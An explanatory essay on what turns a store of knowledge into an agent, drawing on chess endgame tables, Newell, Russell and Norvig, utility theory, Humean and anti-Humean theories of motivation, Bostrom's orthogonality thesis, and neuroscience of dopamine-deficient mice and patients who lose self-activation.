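# Whether an agent needs goals and a scoring function in order to act, and what judgement adds to knowledge of facts

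## What separates a store of knowledge from an agent?

An agent is a system that selects actions, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a self-driving taxi. A store of knowledge, such as an encyclopaedia or a database, only holds information and provides it on request. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what turns a store of knowledge into an agent. Many hold that an agent needs a goal, a state of affairs it acts to bring about. Some add that it needs a scoring function, a rule that gives each option or outcome a number. Others speak of judgement, which covers two abilities. Valuation is deciding how much each outcome is worth, and discernment is seeing which facts, rules or considerations matter in a particular case.

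### A chess table that picks no move

An endgame table is a database of chess positions with only a few pieces left on the board. It lists whether each legal move in each position wins, draws or loses. The free chess site Lichess put the complete seven-piece table online in 2018. There are 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions, according to Lichess contributor revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, and the files take up 18.4 terabytes.

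A player who wants to win looks in the table for a winning move. A teacher who wants to give a nervous pupil a draw looks for a drawing move, and a parent who wants a child to win looks for a losing one. All three read the same entries and believe the same things about the position, so the table does not determine which move each of them chooses. It is a pure predictor, a system whose only output is an estimate of what is or will be the case.

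A table entry can serve as a recommendation only for a player with a particular goal, even when a single move avoids defeat. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had exactly one drawing move on move 66, bishop to h1, and every other move lost. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and a newer, partial eight-piece table confirms it, according to Lichess. The bishop move seems right for a player trying not to lose, but for the parent, who wants to lose, it is the only wrong move. The documentation of *lila-tablebase*, the program Lichess uses to serve the table, does describe the moves as listed "best first", but the programmers chose that order for users who want to win, and reversing it would not change any entry.

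A player who wants to win and knows which moves preserve the win still needs one more kind of fact to win reliably. In a won position a dozen moves may all preserve the win, and a player who chose among them at random could keep preserving it until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. Lichess therefore offers another set of files that give the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate. revoof describes these files as necessary for reliably finishing complicated endings.

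The table also has an assumption about the players' goals built into it. Programmers build it backwards. They list every position with the given pieces and mark those in which one side is already checkmated. A position then counts as won if the side to move has *at least one* move to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if *every* move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The computer repeats this step until no new marks appear, and the remaining positions are draws. The use of "at least one" for wins and "every" for losses rests on the assumption that both sides try to win, or at least to avoid losing.

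The table labels a move as losing if a perfect opponent would win after it, however well the loser resists. But the parent does not intend to resist, and the child is not a perfect opponent. The parent may not lose after a losing move, because the child may blunder, and can still lose easily after a winning move by blundering on the next turn. A table made for such parents would therefore need different entries. The table's entries depend on an objective, even though the table contains no objective for choosing a move.

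### Newell's knowledge level

*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), the computer scientist Allen Newell's first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, gave an influential account of what the table lacks. Engineers describe computers at several levels, such as voltages in a circuit, bits in a register, and symbols in a program. Newell proposed a further level above the program, which describes a system only by its knowledge and goals and leaves out how the machinery works.

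At this level an agent consists of a body (roughly, the set of actions it can perform), knowledge and goals. One law connects them, the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The principle links knowledge to behaviour through goals, but contains no notion of a best action.

Newell regarded a goal as a piece of knowledge, namely knowledge of a state of affairs, but he kept goals apart from other knowledge because of their role. A description of a drawn position has the same content whether an agent merely knows that such positions exist or is trying to reach one. It enters the law of behaviour as the thing the agent strives for only when it is a goal. Adding a sentence that states the goal to the store does not give it this role. If the line "the user wants a draw" is added to the endgame table, it makes a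 difference only once some process selects moves by it.

His definition of knowledge seems to support the opposite view. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. He called it "a potential for generating action", and found it unclear in what sense anything but a rational system could have it. The textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth similarly defines knowledge, in its section *Knowledge and Acting*, as the information about a domain that is used for acting in it. Taken strictly, this means that the endgame table has no knowledge and only its users do. A thing that knows a great deal and never acts would then be impossible by definition.

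Newell reported that programmers also use the word "knowledge" more loosely. They will say that a table in a speech-recognition program "holds" knowledge when they believe that some process could take the table as input and use it to select actions. The chess table is a store of knowledge in this sense. Newell took an element of knowledge to be a relation between a state of the world, an action and a goal that the action would reach, and he allowed for such relations for all the goals an agent might have. The chess table supplies them for winning, drawing and losing, so it can guide actions toward any of these goals but does not favour one.

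Newell pointed out that the principle of rationality leaves many choices open. If several actions lead to the goal, all are equally acceptable. If an agent has two goals, it selects from the actions that serve both. If no action serves both, one has to add preferences for some states of affairs over others, and these preferences do not derive from any higher goal. If outcomes are uncertain, one also has to add a method such as calculating expected values or keeping the greatest possible loss small. Decision theorists had already explored such additions, and Newell denied that they lead to a principle that always determines the action.

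Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's short story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A king catches his daughter's lover and sends him into an arena with two identical doors. A tiger waits behind one, and a lady he will marry waits behind the other. The princess finds out which is which, and learns that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. She signals a door, her lover opens it, and the story stops there. We could not work out which door she chose even from a model that included everything she knew. She knew all the relevant facts and had many goals, but her goals conflicted, and nothing guaranteed that some higher principle would reconcile them. In Newell's words, the "dilemma belongs to the princess, not to the scientist". An explanation of how she did choose may have to describe the underlying machinery, where talk of knowledge and goals no longer helps.

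A decision theorist can close the gap by giving the princess a complete set of preferences over every combination of circumstances, including gambles. Newell objected in a footnote that this "actually abandons the enterprise". He had hoped to derive many actions from a few goals and knowledge of how the world works. In his view, a complete utility function fixes every choice directly, so knowledge no longer connects the action with the goal. Saying that the princess chose the tiger because it ranked higher only repeats that she chose it.

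The complaint is fair when someone infers the preferences from the choice itself, but it is much weaker when a short utility function is stated in advance. Three numbers, for a win, a draw and a loss, are enough to narrow the choice in every position of the endgame table to a set of equally good moves. The table still supplies nearly all the information needed to identify those moves.

### From reflex rules to utilities

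Russell and Norvig (1995) approached the subject as designers in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. They used "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, and used it so broadly that even a clock can count as one. For their main example, an automated taxi, they compared four kinds of program, each with more components than the one before.

A simple reflex agent follows condition–action rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". A simpler example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; if not, it moves right from A or left from B. Such rules fail when the sensors miss something important. A single camera image does not show whether the rear lights on some older cars are brake lights, so an automated taxi has to keep at least the previous image as well. More generally, it needs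 a world model, which is stored information it can use to predict the effects of events and of its own actions. A reflex agent with a world model can keep track of cars it cannot currently see, but it still acts by fixed rules.

At a junction the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the right choice depends on where the passenger is going. A goal-based agent adds a description of the destination and combines it with the same model. This makes the agent more flexible. When it rains, the program updates one fact about its brakes and all the relevant behaviour changes, whereas a designer would have to rewrite many of the reflex agent's rules. A new destination requires only a new goal. An agent with a goal also needs knowledge to choose well. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes a traveller in Arad, Romania, who has to reach Bucharest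 and faces three roads. Without a map, the traveller can do no better than choose one at random.

Many routes reach the destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A goal doesn't rank them, because it only divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. The utility-based agent, the highest type in the hierarchy, assigns each outcome a number, so it can trade speed against safety and weigh the importance of a goal against the chance of reaching it.

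An agent doesn't need everything on the ladder, since the lower rungs are agents too. The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* points out that the two-square vacuum cleaner behaves rationally although its program contains no utility function. Russell and Norvig had already noted in 1995 that an agent need not contain goals, since they may only describe the standard by which its designers judge it.

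That outside standard matters most when an agent learns. An agent can improve its world model by comparing its predictions with what happens. According to the fourth edition, this is almost always worthwhile whatever the standard of success, but learning a reflex rule or a utility function requires information from the standard. A chess program can detect that its opponent is in checkmate, but that observation alone does not make checkmate a good result. Similarly, a taxi that shakes its passengers and receives no tips needs something to count the missing tips as a loss. The vacuum cleaner has no goal inside it because a designer already used the goal to write its rules.

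### Policies, preferences and scores

Every system on the ladder has a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. Russell and Norvig considered the simplest form of policy, a table with an action for every possible history of observations, and estimated that chess would require about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. The endgame table maps a position and a move to an outcome, while a policy table maps a position to a move. To turn the endgame table into a policy table, a programmer ranks the outcomes, say win over draw over loss, and for each position keeps one move that leads to the best outcome available. The new table holds less information, and the parent can no longer use it. A simple program that looks up the move and plays it is an agent, though neither the program nor the table contains a goal.

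The order the programmer fixed is a preference, a ranking of one option or outcome above another. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in its section *Preference*, distinguishes ordinal preferences, where only the order matters, from cardinal ones, where the size of the difference also matters. Someone who ranks cappuccino over black coffee and black coffee over tea has an ordinal preference, but they need a cardinal one to decide how much mess in the kitchen a better cup is worth.

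A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences over gambles. *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action* (Poole and Mackworth, 2026) describes a way to find these numbers that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The agent then chooses between some outcome O for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The utility of O is the value of p at which the agent finds the two options equally good. A chess player who finds a draw exactly as good as a coin toss between winning and losing gives the draw a utility of 0.5. A player who must win the last round to take the tournament may give it 0. The agent then takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*)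 × u(*o*). The lecture notes *Decisions under Uncertainty* show that a goal is a crude special case, in which outcomes that satisfy it have utility 1 and all others 0. Decision theorists have proved that an agent's preferences must fit such numbers under certain conditions, but the definition alone does not require any agent to have a utility function.

"Scoring function" is a wider term, and arguments about whether agents need one often go wrong because the score can sit in different places.

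- **In training.** An algorithm adjusts a learning system so that a loss falls or a reward rises. This loss or reward is the training objective, and the finished system need not represent it. The assumption that both sides play to win had a comparable part in building the endgame table, though no learning took place.
- **At the moment of choice.** The system computes a number for each option and takes the highest, as the utility-based taxi does.
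- **In an observer's description.** A spectator who watches the parent throw away one won game after another may assign the parent a high utility for losing. Newell's goals are of this kind as well, since an observer ascribes them in order to predict what the agent will do.

A system can be trained with a score, use one to choose its actions, or be described by an observer as maximising one, and any of these can be true without the others. A taxi that learned its braking rule from rewards, and now brakes whenever the rule applies, was trained with a score but doesn't use one to make decisions. If its designers instead write a utility function by hand, the taxi uses a score to choose its actions without having been trained on one. An observer can describe either taxi as maximising safety.

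The claim that an agent needs goals and a scoring function has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form is that no system can select an action unless it contains a goal and uses a score to choose. *Preference* comes close to this when it gives more desirable outcomes as the only reason to choose one action over another. The two-square vacuum cleaner is a counterexample to the strong form. The weak form covers only agents that must cope with new destinations, conflicting aims and uncertain results. It is much harder to dismiss, because fixed rules and single goals run into trouble in those cases.

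The weak form is only the claim that information about how things are, and about what each action would lead to, does not settle which action a system takes. Something else has to favour one action, such as a number, a ranking, a goal, a fixed rule or a coin toss. Poole and Mackworth quote the exchange in which Alice tells the Cheshire Cat that she does not much care where she gets to, and the Cat answers that then it does not matter which way she goes. Alice can still set off down a road, but what she knows about the roads will not have determined her choice. The endgame table supports the weak form, but it is a narrow case, because its entries cover only the results of moves, and some philosophers reject David Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone to act. They hold that a person who sees that an action is right may need no further motive.

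## Can knowledge of facts alone move anyone to act?

The parent who wants to lose at chess and the player who wants to win have the same beliefs about the position but choose opposite moves. A natural explanation is that they have different desires. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, generalises this explanation, holding that belief never produces action without a separate desire. Most critics of the theory accept that facts about chess positions cannot move anyone to act by themselves, but think that some other beliefs can, such as the belief that one ought to keep a promise.

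### Aristotle and Hume

Aristotle wrote in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that thought itself "moves nothing", except for practical thought that aims at an end. He held that action begins with choice, and that choice comes from desire together with reasoning toward a goal. He also gave reasoning considerable authority over desire. In a good choice, the reasoning is true, the desire is right, and the desire pursues what the reasoning asserts. Aristotle therefore thought a desire could be wrong in itself, which Hume denied.

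In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reasoning only traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up a debt only to learn what sum will pay it. Knowing that one thing causes another makes no difference to people who care about neither. Reasoning can steer an impulse, but the impulse comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. Hume inferred that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason cannot produce one.

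Hume also argued that a passion such as anger does not represent anything, so it cannot be false or contradict a truth. He therefore thought it "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He held that a passion is unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief that something exists or that some means will work. For example, people who long for a fruit stop wanting it once they learn that it tastes bad.

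One objection is that people often act without feeling any passion. Hume answered that some passions are calm. Kindness to children, love of life and a general appetite for good disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason, and we know them mostly by their effects. This is plausible, but a desire that nobody feels is hard to rule out. Much of the later dispute is about how to tell whether such a desire exists.

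Hume may not have held the theory named after him. Sandis points out in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* that Hume treated belief as a kind of feeling that can influence the passions. On this reading, Hume denied motivating power only to beliefs reached by reason alone, and he thought that moral beliefs do move people.

### Davidson's pairs and Smith's direction of fit

Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). In his account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. A woman flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson argued that the attitude and the belief together also cause the action. Suppose James wants to please his mother and knows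 that going to church would please her, but goes only to meet a friend. Pleasing her is a reason for him to go, but it isn't why he goes, and Davidson thought that only a causal connection could explain the difference.

Pro attitudes include urges and wants, even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint in someone who never thinks it worth doing. They also include moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions, so a man who keeps a promise only because he thinks it right has a pro attitude. Davidson's account fits him, but it leaves open whether his moral view is a belief or a desire.

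Michael Smith argued, in 1987 and 1994, that knowledge of facts can't move anyone to act without a desire. His argument starts from direction of fit. Suppose a lecturer's diary has the entry "papers returned Thursday", and on Friday the papers are still on the desk. The lecturer should cross out the entry if it was a record, but get on with the papers if it was a plan. Beliefs are like records because they are meant to match the world, while desires are like plans because the world is meant to match them. Smith restated this metaphor in terms of what the two states tend to do: a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to survive this perception and dispose the person to make *p* true.

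Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out the steps of the argument before attacking it:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason, the kind that explains what a person does, has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. The third step does not follow from the first two, so Smith also had to rule out a state that is both belief and desire, which philosophers call a "besire". He argued that such a state is incoherent, because it would tend both to disappear and to persist when the person perceived that *p* is false.

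This argument fails because the two directions of fit can belong to different contents. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of the belief that racism is wrong. A person would give up this belief given good evidence that racism is not wrong. The belief disposes them to reduce racism, and nobody has to try to make it true that racism is wrong. Bromwich makes the same point about adultery.

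Smith also argued that belief can occur without motivation in practice, because he thought depressed people can keep their moral views and lose all motivation to act on them. Bromwich replies that many studies find distorted thinking in depression, so Smith cannot just assume that the views survive. But people can be too pessimistic about their future and still believe that they owe a friend a visit. The disagreement is partly clinical, so imagined examples will not settle it.

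Philip Pettit had already concluded in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments did not decide the central issue. In Holton's view, the remaining argument is that, for simplicity, we should do without besires if beliefs and desires explain everything that besires explain.

### The stronger theory

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still explains an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. But in 1994 he also argued that beliefs can create desires, because a rational person who judges that they would want something if fully rational will come to want it. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, objected that reason is then hardly the slave of the passions, since it can raise "an army of new desires" against them.

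Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, therefore combined two theses:

- Desire is necessary for action, and no mental states are necessary for it other than a desire and a belief about means.
- Reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises.

Smith accepts something close to the first thesis and rejects the second. Together, the two theses imply that reasoning from beliefs alone never leads to action. If moral judgements are beliefs and motivate by themselves, the stronger theory is false.

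Sinhababu claims that the theses are true of human beings. He thinks agents with a different psychology are possible, so even if he is right, his theory does not show that every agent needs desires.

### How reasons might come first

In his 1970 book *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but denied that the desire always explains the action. For example, a man who has just eaten might buy food for tomorrow because he will be hungry then. We can say that he wants to buy the food, but he wants to because he sees a reason to, and he doesn't need a present appetite to see it.

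Nagel thought that even when people act on ordinary thirst, they can do so because they recognise that the end gives them a reason to take the means. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* discusses his example of a thirsty person who puts a coin in a vending machine. Thirst is a desire for a drink, so something has to explain why the person is also motivated to put the coin in. A Humean can say that human minds happen to work this way. But we can imagine a mind in which thirst and the same belief about the machine lead someone to throw the coin away. Nagel thought that putting the coin in makes sense and throwing it away does not, and that a mere fact about how human minds work doesn't capture this difference.

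Finlay replies that no further reason is needed to connect desiring an end with being motivated to pursue it, because desiring an end is, in part, being motivated toward what one believes are the means. Someone who felt no pull toward the machine, or toward any other way of getting the drink, would not really want the drink. This is a good answer to the puzzle about the coin, but it builds motivation into the definition of desire, so it gives no independent evidence that a desire lies behind every action.

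Stephen Darwall offered a fuller case, which Sinhababu examines at length. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware of suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers with low wages and lung disease, whose employers have broken the law to stop them forming a union. Shocked, she spends a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thought her awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that any desire she now has to help them came from this awareness.

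Sinhababu thinks Roberta's shock is evidence that she already wanted others not to suffer, because people feel displeasure when they learn that something they care about is going badly. She had seldom thought about suffering, but people can have desires they seldom think about. Sinhababu rarely thinks about his mother coming to harm, yet he strongly wants her to be safe from it. He also imagines Pinkerton, a man with a sadistic streak who despises workers. Pinkerton sees the same film, understands it equally well, and looks for a summer job helping the company break the union.

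Like Nagel, John McDowell allowed that a desire is always present when someone acts. But he argued in 1978 that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can be enough to explain what they do, and that we credit them with a desire only afterwards, because they acted. He would deny that Pinkerton understands the film equally well. Pinkerton knows the wages and the diagnoses, but he does not see the suffering as a reason to help. The story of the film does not show whether he lacks a desire or fails to see something, so he is not a clear case of the same beliefs with different desires.

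Jonathan Dancy went further and held that a person's motivation can consist entirely of beliefs. Sandis uses a distinction of Dancy's to explain how desires could still matter. A match will not light without oxygen, but we don't usually say that the oxygen lit it. Similarly, a desire might enable a belief to motivate someone without being part of the motivation. If so, showing that people never act without desire would not show that desire supplies the motivation.

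Thomas Scanlon denied even that a desire is always present, in the ordinary sense in which the thing desired keeps striking a person in a favourable light. Someone who has to give a friend bad news may dread it, see nothing attractive in it, and do it because the friend ought to know. Scanlon held that the motive comes from seeing a consideration as a reason. Smith grants that a helper attends to the other person's need and not to their own desire, but replies that the need moves the helper only because the desire is in the background. He adds that perverse people sometimes do something because they see reasons against it, so people can be moved by something that doesn't look to them like a good reason.

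Michael Huemer gives the boldest statement of the opposing view in *Moral Motivation*. A belief that the airport train is about to leave does not favour boarding it, because it leaves open whether reaching the airport would be good or bad. The belief that going to the airport is good does favour boarding. Huemer suggests that the Humean theory seems obvious only because its defenders look at beliefs like the one about the train's departure. People sometimes want very much to do something but hold back because they judge that it would be unjust or dishonourable. They might do so even when all their appetites and emotions favour doing it.

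Huemer also says that a judgement and an inclination have no common scale of strength, so neither is simply "the stronger motive". This leaves it unclear why the same judgement prevails one evening and fails the next. Sinhababu's explanation is that vivid images strengthen a desire's effect on behaviour more than its effect on reflective judgement. In his example, he watches television at two in the morning while telling himself to go to bed, because the programme is vivid and the morning's workshop is not.

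### A promise to mark papers

A lecturer has promised to return the students' papers tomorrow. As the lecturer sits down to a long night of marking, friends come by on their way to a party. The lecturer stays behind and tells them, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do."

In Sinhababu's account of this case, the lecturer has two desires. One is a positive desire to go to the party, the kind that brings delight or disappointment. The other is an aversion to breaking promises, the kind that brings anxiety or relief. The aversion is stronger, and the lecturer believes that marking tonight is the only way to keep the promise. On this account, "not what I want to do" means only that the lecturer has no positive desire to mark. The account also fits how a tempted lecturer feels, since the party seems exciting and the thought of facing the students without their papers is worse than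 disappointing.

A steadier lecturer may feel almost nothing about the promise and never consider breaking it. Sinhababu thinks such a person stays calm because they have no vivid images in mind. Obligation is an abstract idea, and reliable people don't dwell on failing. He would likewise calmly refuse 100 dollars to jump from a fourth-storey window, because he would never get as far as imagining the fall.

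Huemer or Scanlon would say that the lecturer marks the papers because the lecturer sees that the promise is a reason to mark them. Nagel could add that seeing the reason produces a desire to mark. The party remains tempting, but the lecturer need not weigh it against the promise. Scanlon compares a head of department who leaves personal interests out of a decision altogether instead of weighing them. Sinhababu answers that such a person also has an aversion to letting those interests determine the decision.

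Both accounts predict that the papers get marked. Sinhababu prefers his own because it is simpler. He argues that every account needs aversions to explain why a person surrounded by bees moves away, so a critic who also posits motivating beliefs adds an unnecessary kind of motive. Simplicity is a fair reason to choose between accounts that make the same predictions, but these two don't quite. Suppose the lecturer had never cared about promises, and a colleague's argument showed convincingly that they are binding. Nagel would allow the argument to create a motive without any earlier desire, whereas Sinhababu would require one among the premises of the reasoning, perhaps a wish to treat students fairly. This difference is hard to test because almost everyone has some earlier desire that could fill that role.

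### Is the theory true by definition?

If "desire" means whatever moves a person to act, then every action comes from a desire, and no example could show otherwise. The lecturer who acts on a judgement would have a desire simply because the lecturer acted. Huemer points out that nothing of interest follows from this, and Holton warns Smith against slipping into this use of the word. A wide term such as "pro attitude" makes the slip easier, because it can include the moral judgements in dispute.

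Sinhababu avoids the problem by giving desire other marks besides action. Desire directs attention toward its object, brings pleasure when success becomes more likely and displeasure when it becomes less likely, and grows stronger with vivid images of its object. These marks make the theory testable. If it is right, the calm lecturer should start to feel anxious when picturing the students' faces.

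They also expose the theory to counterexamples. Holton mentions Warren Quinn's case of a man who switches on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. We hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. A Humean can deny that the man acts intentionally, but needs a reason other than the missing desire. Intentions raise a similar difficulty, because they seem to move people and, as Holton observes, are under our control in a way that desires are not.

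Arruda (2019), in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong*, argues that desires motivate through features they happen to have, not through something essential to them such as direction of fit. If so, another kind of state might have the same features and so motivate too. The dispute would also be easier to settle if a belief that something is good could be a desire for it, but the philosopher David Lewis showed that one precise version of this idea conflicts with decision theory.

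So the theory does not show that every agent needs a desire. The two-square vacuum cleaner feels no pleasure or displeasure, so it has no desires in Sinhababu's sense, yet it still cleans the floor. In the broad sense of the word, even the vacuum cleaner "desires" to suck up dirt, but this only restates that it does so.

### Blackburn's tortoise

Simon Blackburn defended a Humean conclusion without a theory of what desires are. His 1995 paper *Practical Tortoise Raising* adapts a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which the Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still does not accept Z. Achilles can keep adding premises forever, because drawing a conclusion is something a thinker must do in addition to accepting the premises.

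Blackburn made the same point about the will. The lecturer could accept "I promised", "promises ought to be kept" and "marking these papers is the best thing to do", and still go to the party. The lecturer could also accept "one should do what is best" and still go. Accepting statements, however many, is never the same as starting to mark. Blackburn concluded that deliberation ends in action only if there is something more, which facts and reasoning do not control.

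McDowell or Huemer could object that a lecturer who goes out without a qualm doesn't sincerely believe what she says about what is best, because anyone who did would feel some pull to act on it. Blackburn can reply that this objection includes the extra element in the meaning of "believe", and that registering a fact would still not be enough to move anyone to act.

The argument also applies to desires if they appear on the list as facts. The lecturer can add "I want to keep my promise", note that it is true, and still leave. Adding this statement doesn't produce action, just as writing a goal into the endgame table doesn't. The desire itself has to influence what the person does, because a report of it is only another premise.

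The regress also doesn't show that the missing element has to be a desire. The Tortoise in Carroll's story lacks the disposition to infer Z, which ordinary thinkers have without any special desire to be logical. A person might similarly have a settled disposition to do what they judge best. A Humean can call this disposition a desire, but then the theory again risks being true by definition. Kant noticed a related regress in rules, in which a person who needed a further rule to apply each rule would never apply any.

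### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom took up the question for artificial agents in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate more and more decimal places of pi.

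Bostrom says the thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory, though the thesis sounds like Hume's remark about the scratched finger. The theory helps by removing the objection that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, which would by themselves produce certain motives. Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motives those beliefs produce. High intelligence might not bring those particular beliefs. Or a system might be built so differently from us that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires.

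Whether Huemer would accept Bostrom's thesis depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he leaves open whether some final goals are irrational in a fuller sense. Huemer could therefore accept the thesis and still hold that an agent devoted to the digits of pi fails to see what is worth doing. If he counted the ability to see what is worth doing as part of intelligence, he would reject the thesis, but he would be using the word differently from Bostrom.

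The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible. It does not cover which goals a particular method of building AI systems is likely to produce, or whether a highly intelligent system could have no final goal.

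## What happens to people and animals that know but no longer want?

Imagined cases such as the lecturer with the papers don't settle the dispute over desire, partly because nobody can remove a person's desires without changing their beliefs. Genetic engineering and brain damage sometimes come close. Some animals and patients keep much of what they know but lose almost all urge to act on it.

### Mice without dopamine

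Richard Palmiter's group at the University of Washington bred mice that cannot make dopamine, a chemical that certain nerve cells use to signal to others. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, recall that such mice starve to death even when tasty food is freely available, but eat readily once they have dopamine. Daily injections of L-dopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, keep them alive. Each injection works for about eight hours, and a day later their dopamine is below 1% of the normal level.

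A mouse might starve beside food because it doesn't know where the food is, doesn't enjoy it, or can't move. These causes are hard to tell apart in an animal that barely moves, so Palmiter's group gave the mice caffeine, which makes them move about and eat without restoring dopamine. In an earlier experiment that Robinson and colleagues describe, mice on caffeine explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They chose arms at random, though they ate all the food whenever they entered the right one. The experimenters then gave them L-dopa, and on the first day the mice preferred the arm with the food. They must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, even though they had not sought it out.

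The mice also enjoy sugar and saccharin. *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, 2005) tested whether they find morphine rewarding too. On three days, each mouse received salt water in one compartment of a box and morphine in another, with no dopamine or caffeine in its system. The experimenters later gave it caffeine and let it roam. They tested 39 of these mice and 39 ordinary ones, spread over four doses of morphine. At the two higher doses, both kinds came to prefer the morphine compartment about equally. At the lowest dose, the mice without dopamine showed no preference, but another group did when given L-dopa instead of caffeine for the test. The experimenters concluded that mice can enjoy rewards and learn about them without dopamine, but that dopamine matters for seeking them.

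Many researchers in the 1980s thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes how experiments on animals' immediate reactions to tastes helped change this view. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed in 1998 that dopamine instead makes a cue attractive. Without dopamine, an animal may know that a cue predicts food and still not be drawn to the cue.

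However, the separation is not complete. The mice in the morphine experiment also had no dopamine during the test, yet at the higher doses they spent more time where they had received the drug. Some preferences can evidently guide movement without dopamine, at least in mice given caffeine.

Mice without dopamine also fail to learn some things. Robinson and colleagues gave ten of them L-dopa and taught them to press levers for food. For the next twelve days, only one of two levers worked, and a blinking light marked it. Five mice on L-dopa came to prefer this lever, but five on caffeine did not. When the caffeine group then received L-dopa, it developed the preference gradually, which suggests that it still had most of the learning to do. It did so faster than the first group, however, so these mice may have learned something while on caffeine. During that time they had pressed the lever,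 wandered around the chamber and reached the food late. They may have reached it too late to connect it with the press, in which case weak motivation can prevent learning as well as action.

### Patients who wait for a prompt

In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described two patients with damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain. One had been stung by a wasp and the other had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. Both did almost nothing on their own initiative, although their intelligence seemed intact and the second acted properly when told to. Laplane attributed this to the loss of a system for "auto-activation", and neurologists now often call the syndrome loss of self-activation.

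*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) collects Laplane's cases and others. One morning, the parents of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica left her on a bench in the village square for a short rest, and they found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she lay under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she did not move as the shade shifted. A 64-year-old retired police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any.

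Habib and a colleague also followed a 60-year-old professor for more than seven years after small strokes on both sides of the brain. Before the strokes, he usually started work at three in the morning. Afterwards he had to force himself out of bed, and he said of food, "I only eat by principle". He answered questions briefly and well, but in seven years he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the first question, and said afterwards that he had been thinking of nothing. The endgame table is similar in that it contains correct answers, but someone has to look them up.

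The professor said that he did things only because he ought to, without liking them. A critic of the Humean theory could see him as someone who acts on judgement without desire. A Humean could reply that he still had some aversion to neglecting his duties, though his doctors saw no anxiety in him. Either way, his sense of what he ought to do got him to some board meetings but never led him to speak up at one.

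His thinking was partly impaired too. His memory was normal, but on a test that requires patients to work out unstated rules for sorting cards, he failed to find even the first rule in 50 attempts. Habib cites a clearer case from another team, a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, a nearby region that relays signals. His memory and reasoning were poor at first but recovered over the following year, while his inertia did not change. Other patients seldom recover their initiative, according to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*.

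A patient who registers that something is valuable may still not try harder to get it. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, compared thirteen patients who had lost self-activation with thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. In one task the patients were told how hard to squeeze a handgrip, and in another they could win different amounts of money by squeezing harder. The two groups did equally well when they followed instructions, and their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, responded similarly to the money. But the patients who had lost self-activation squeezed no harder for larger sums.

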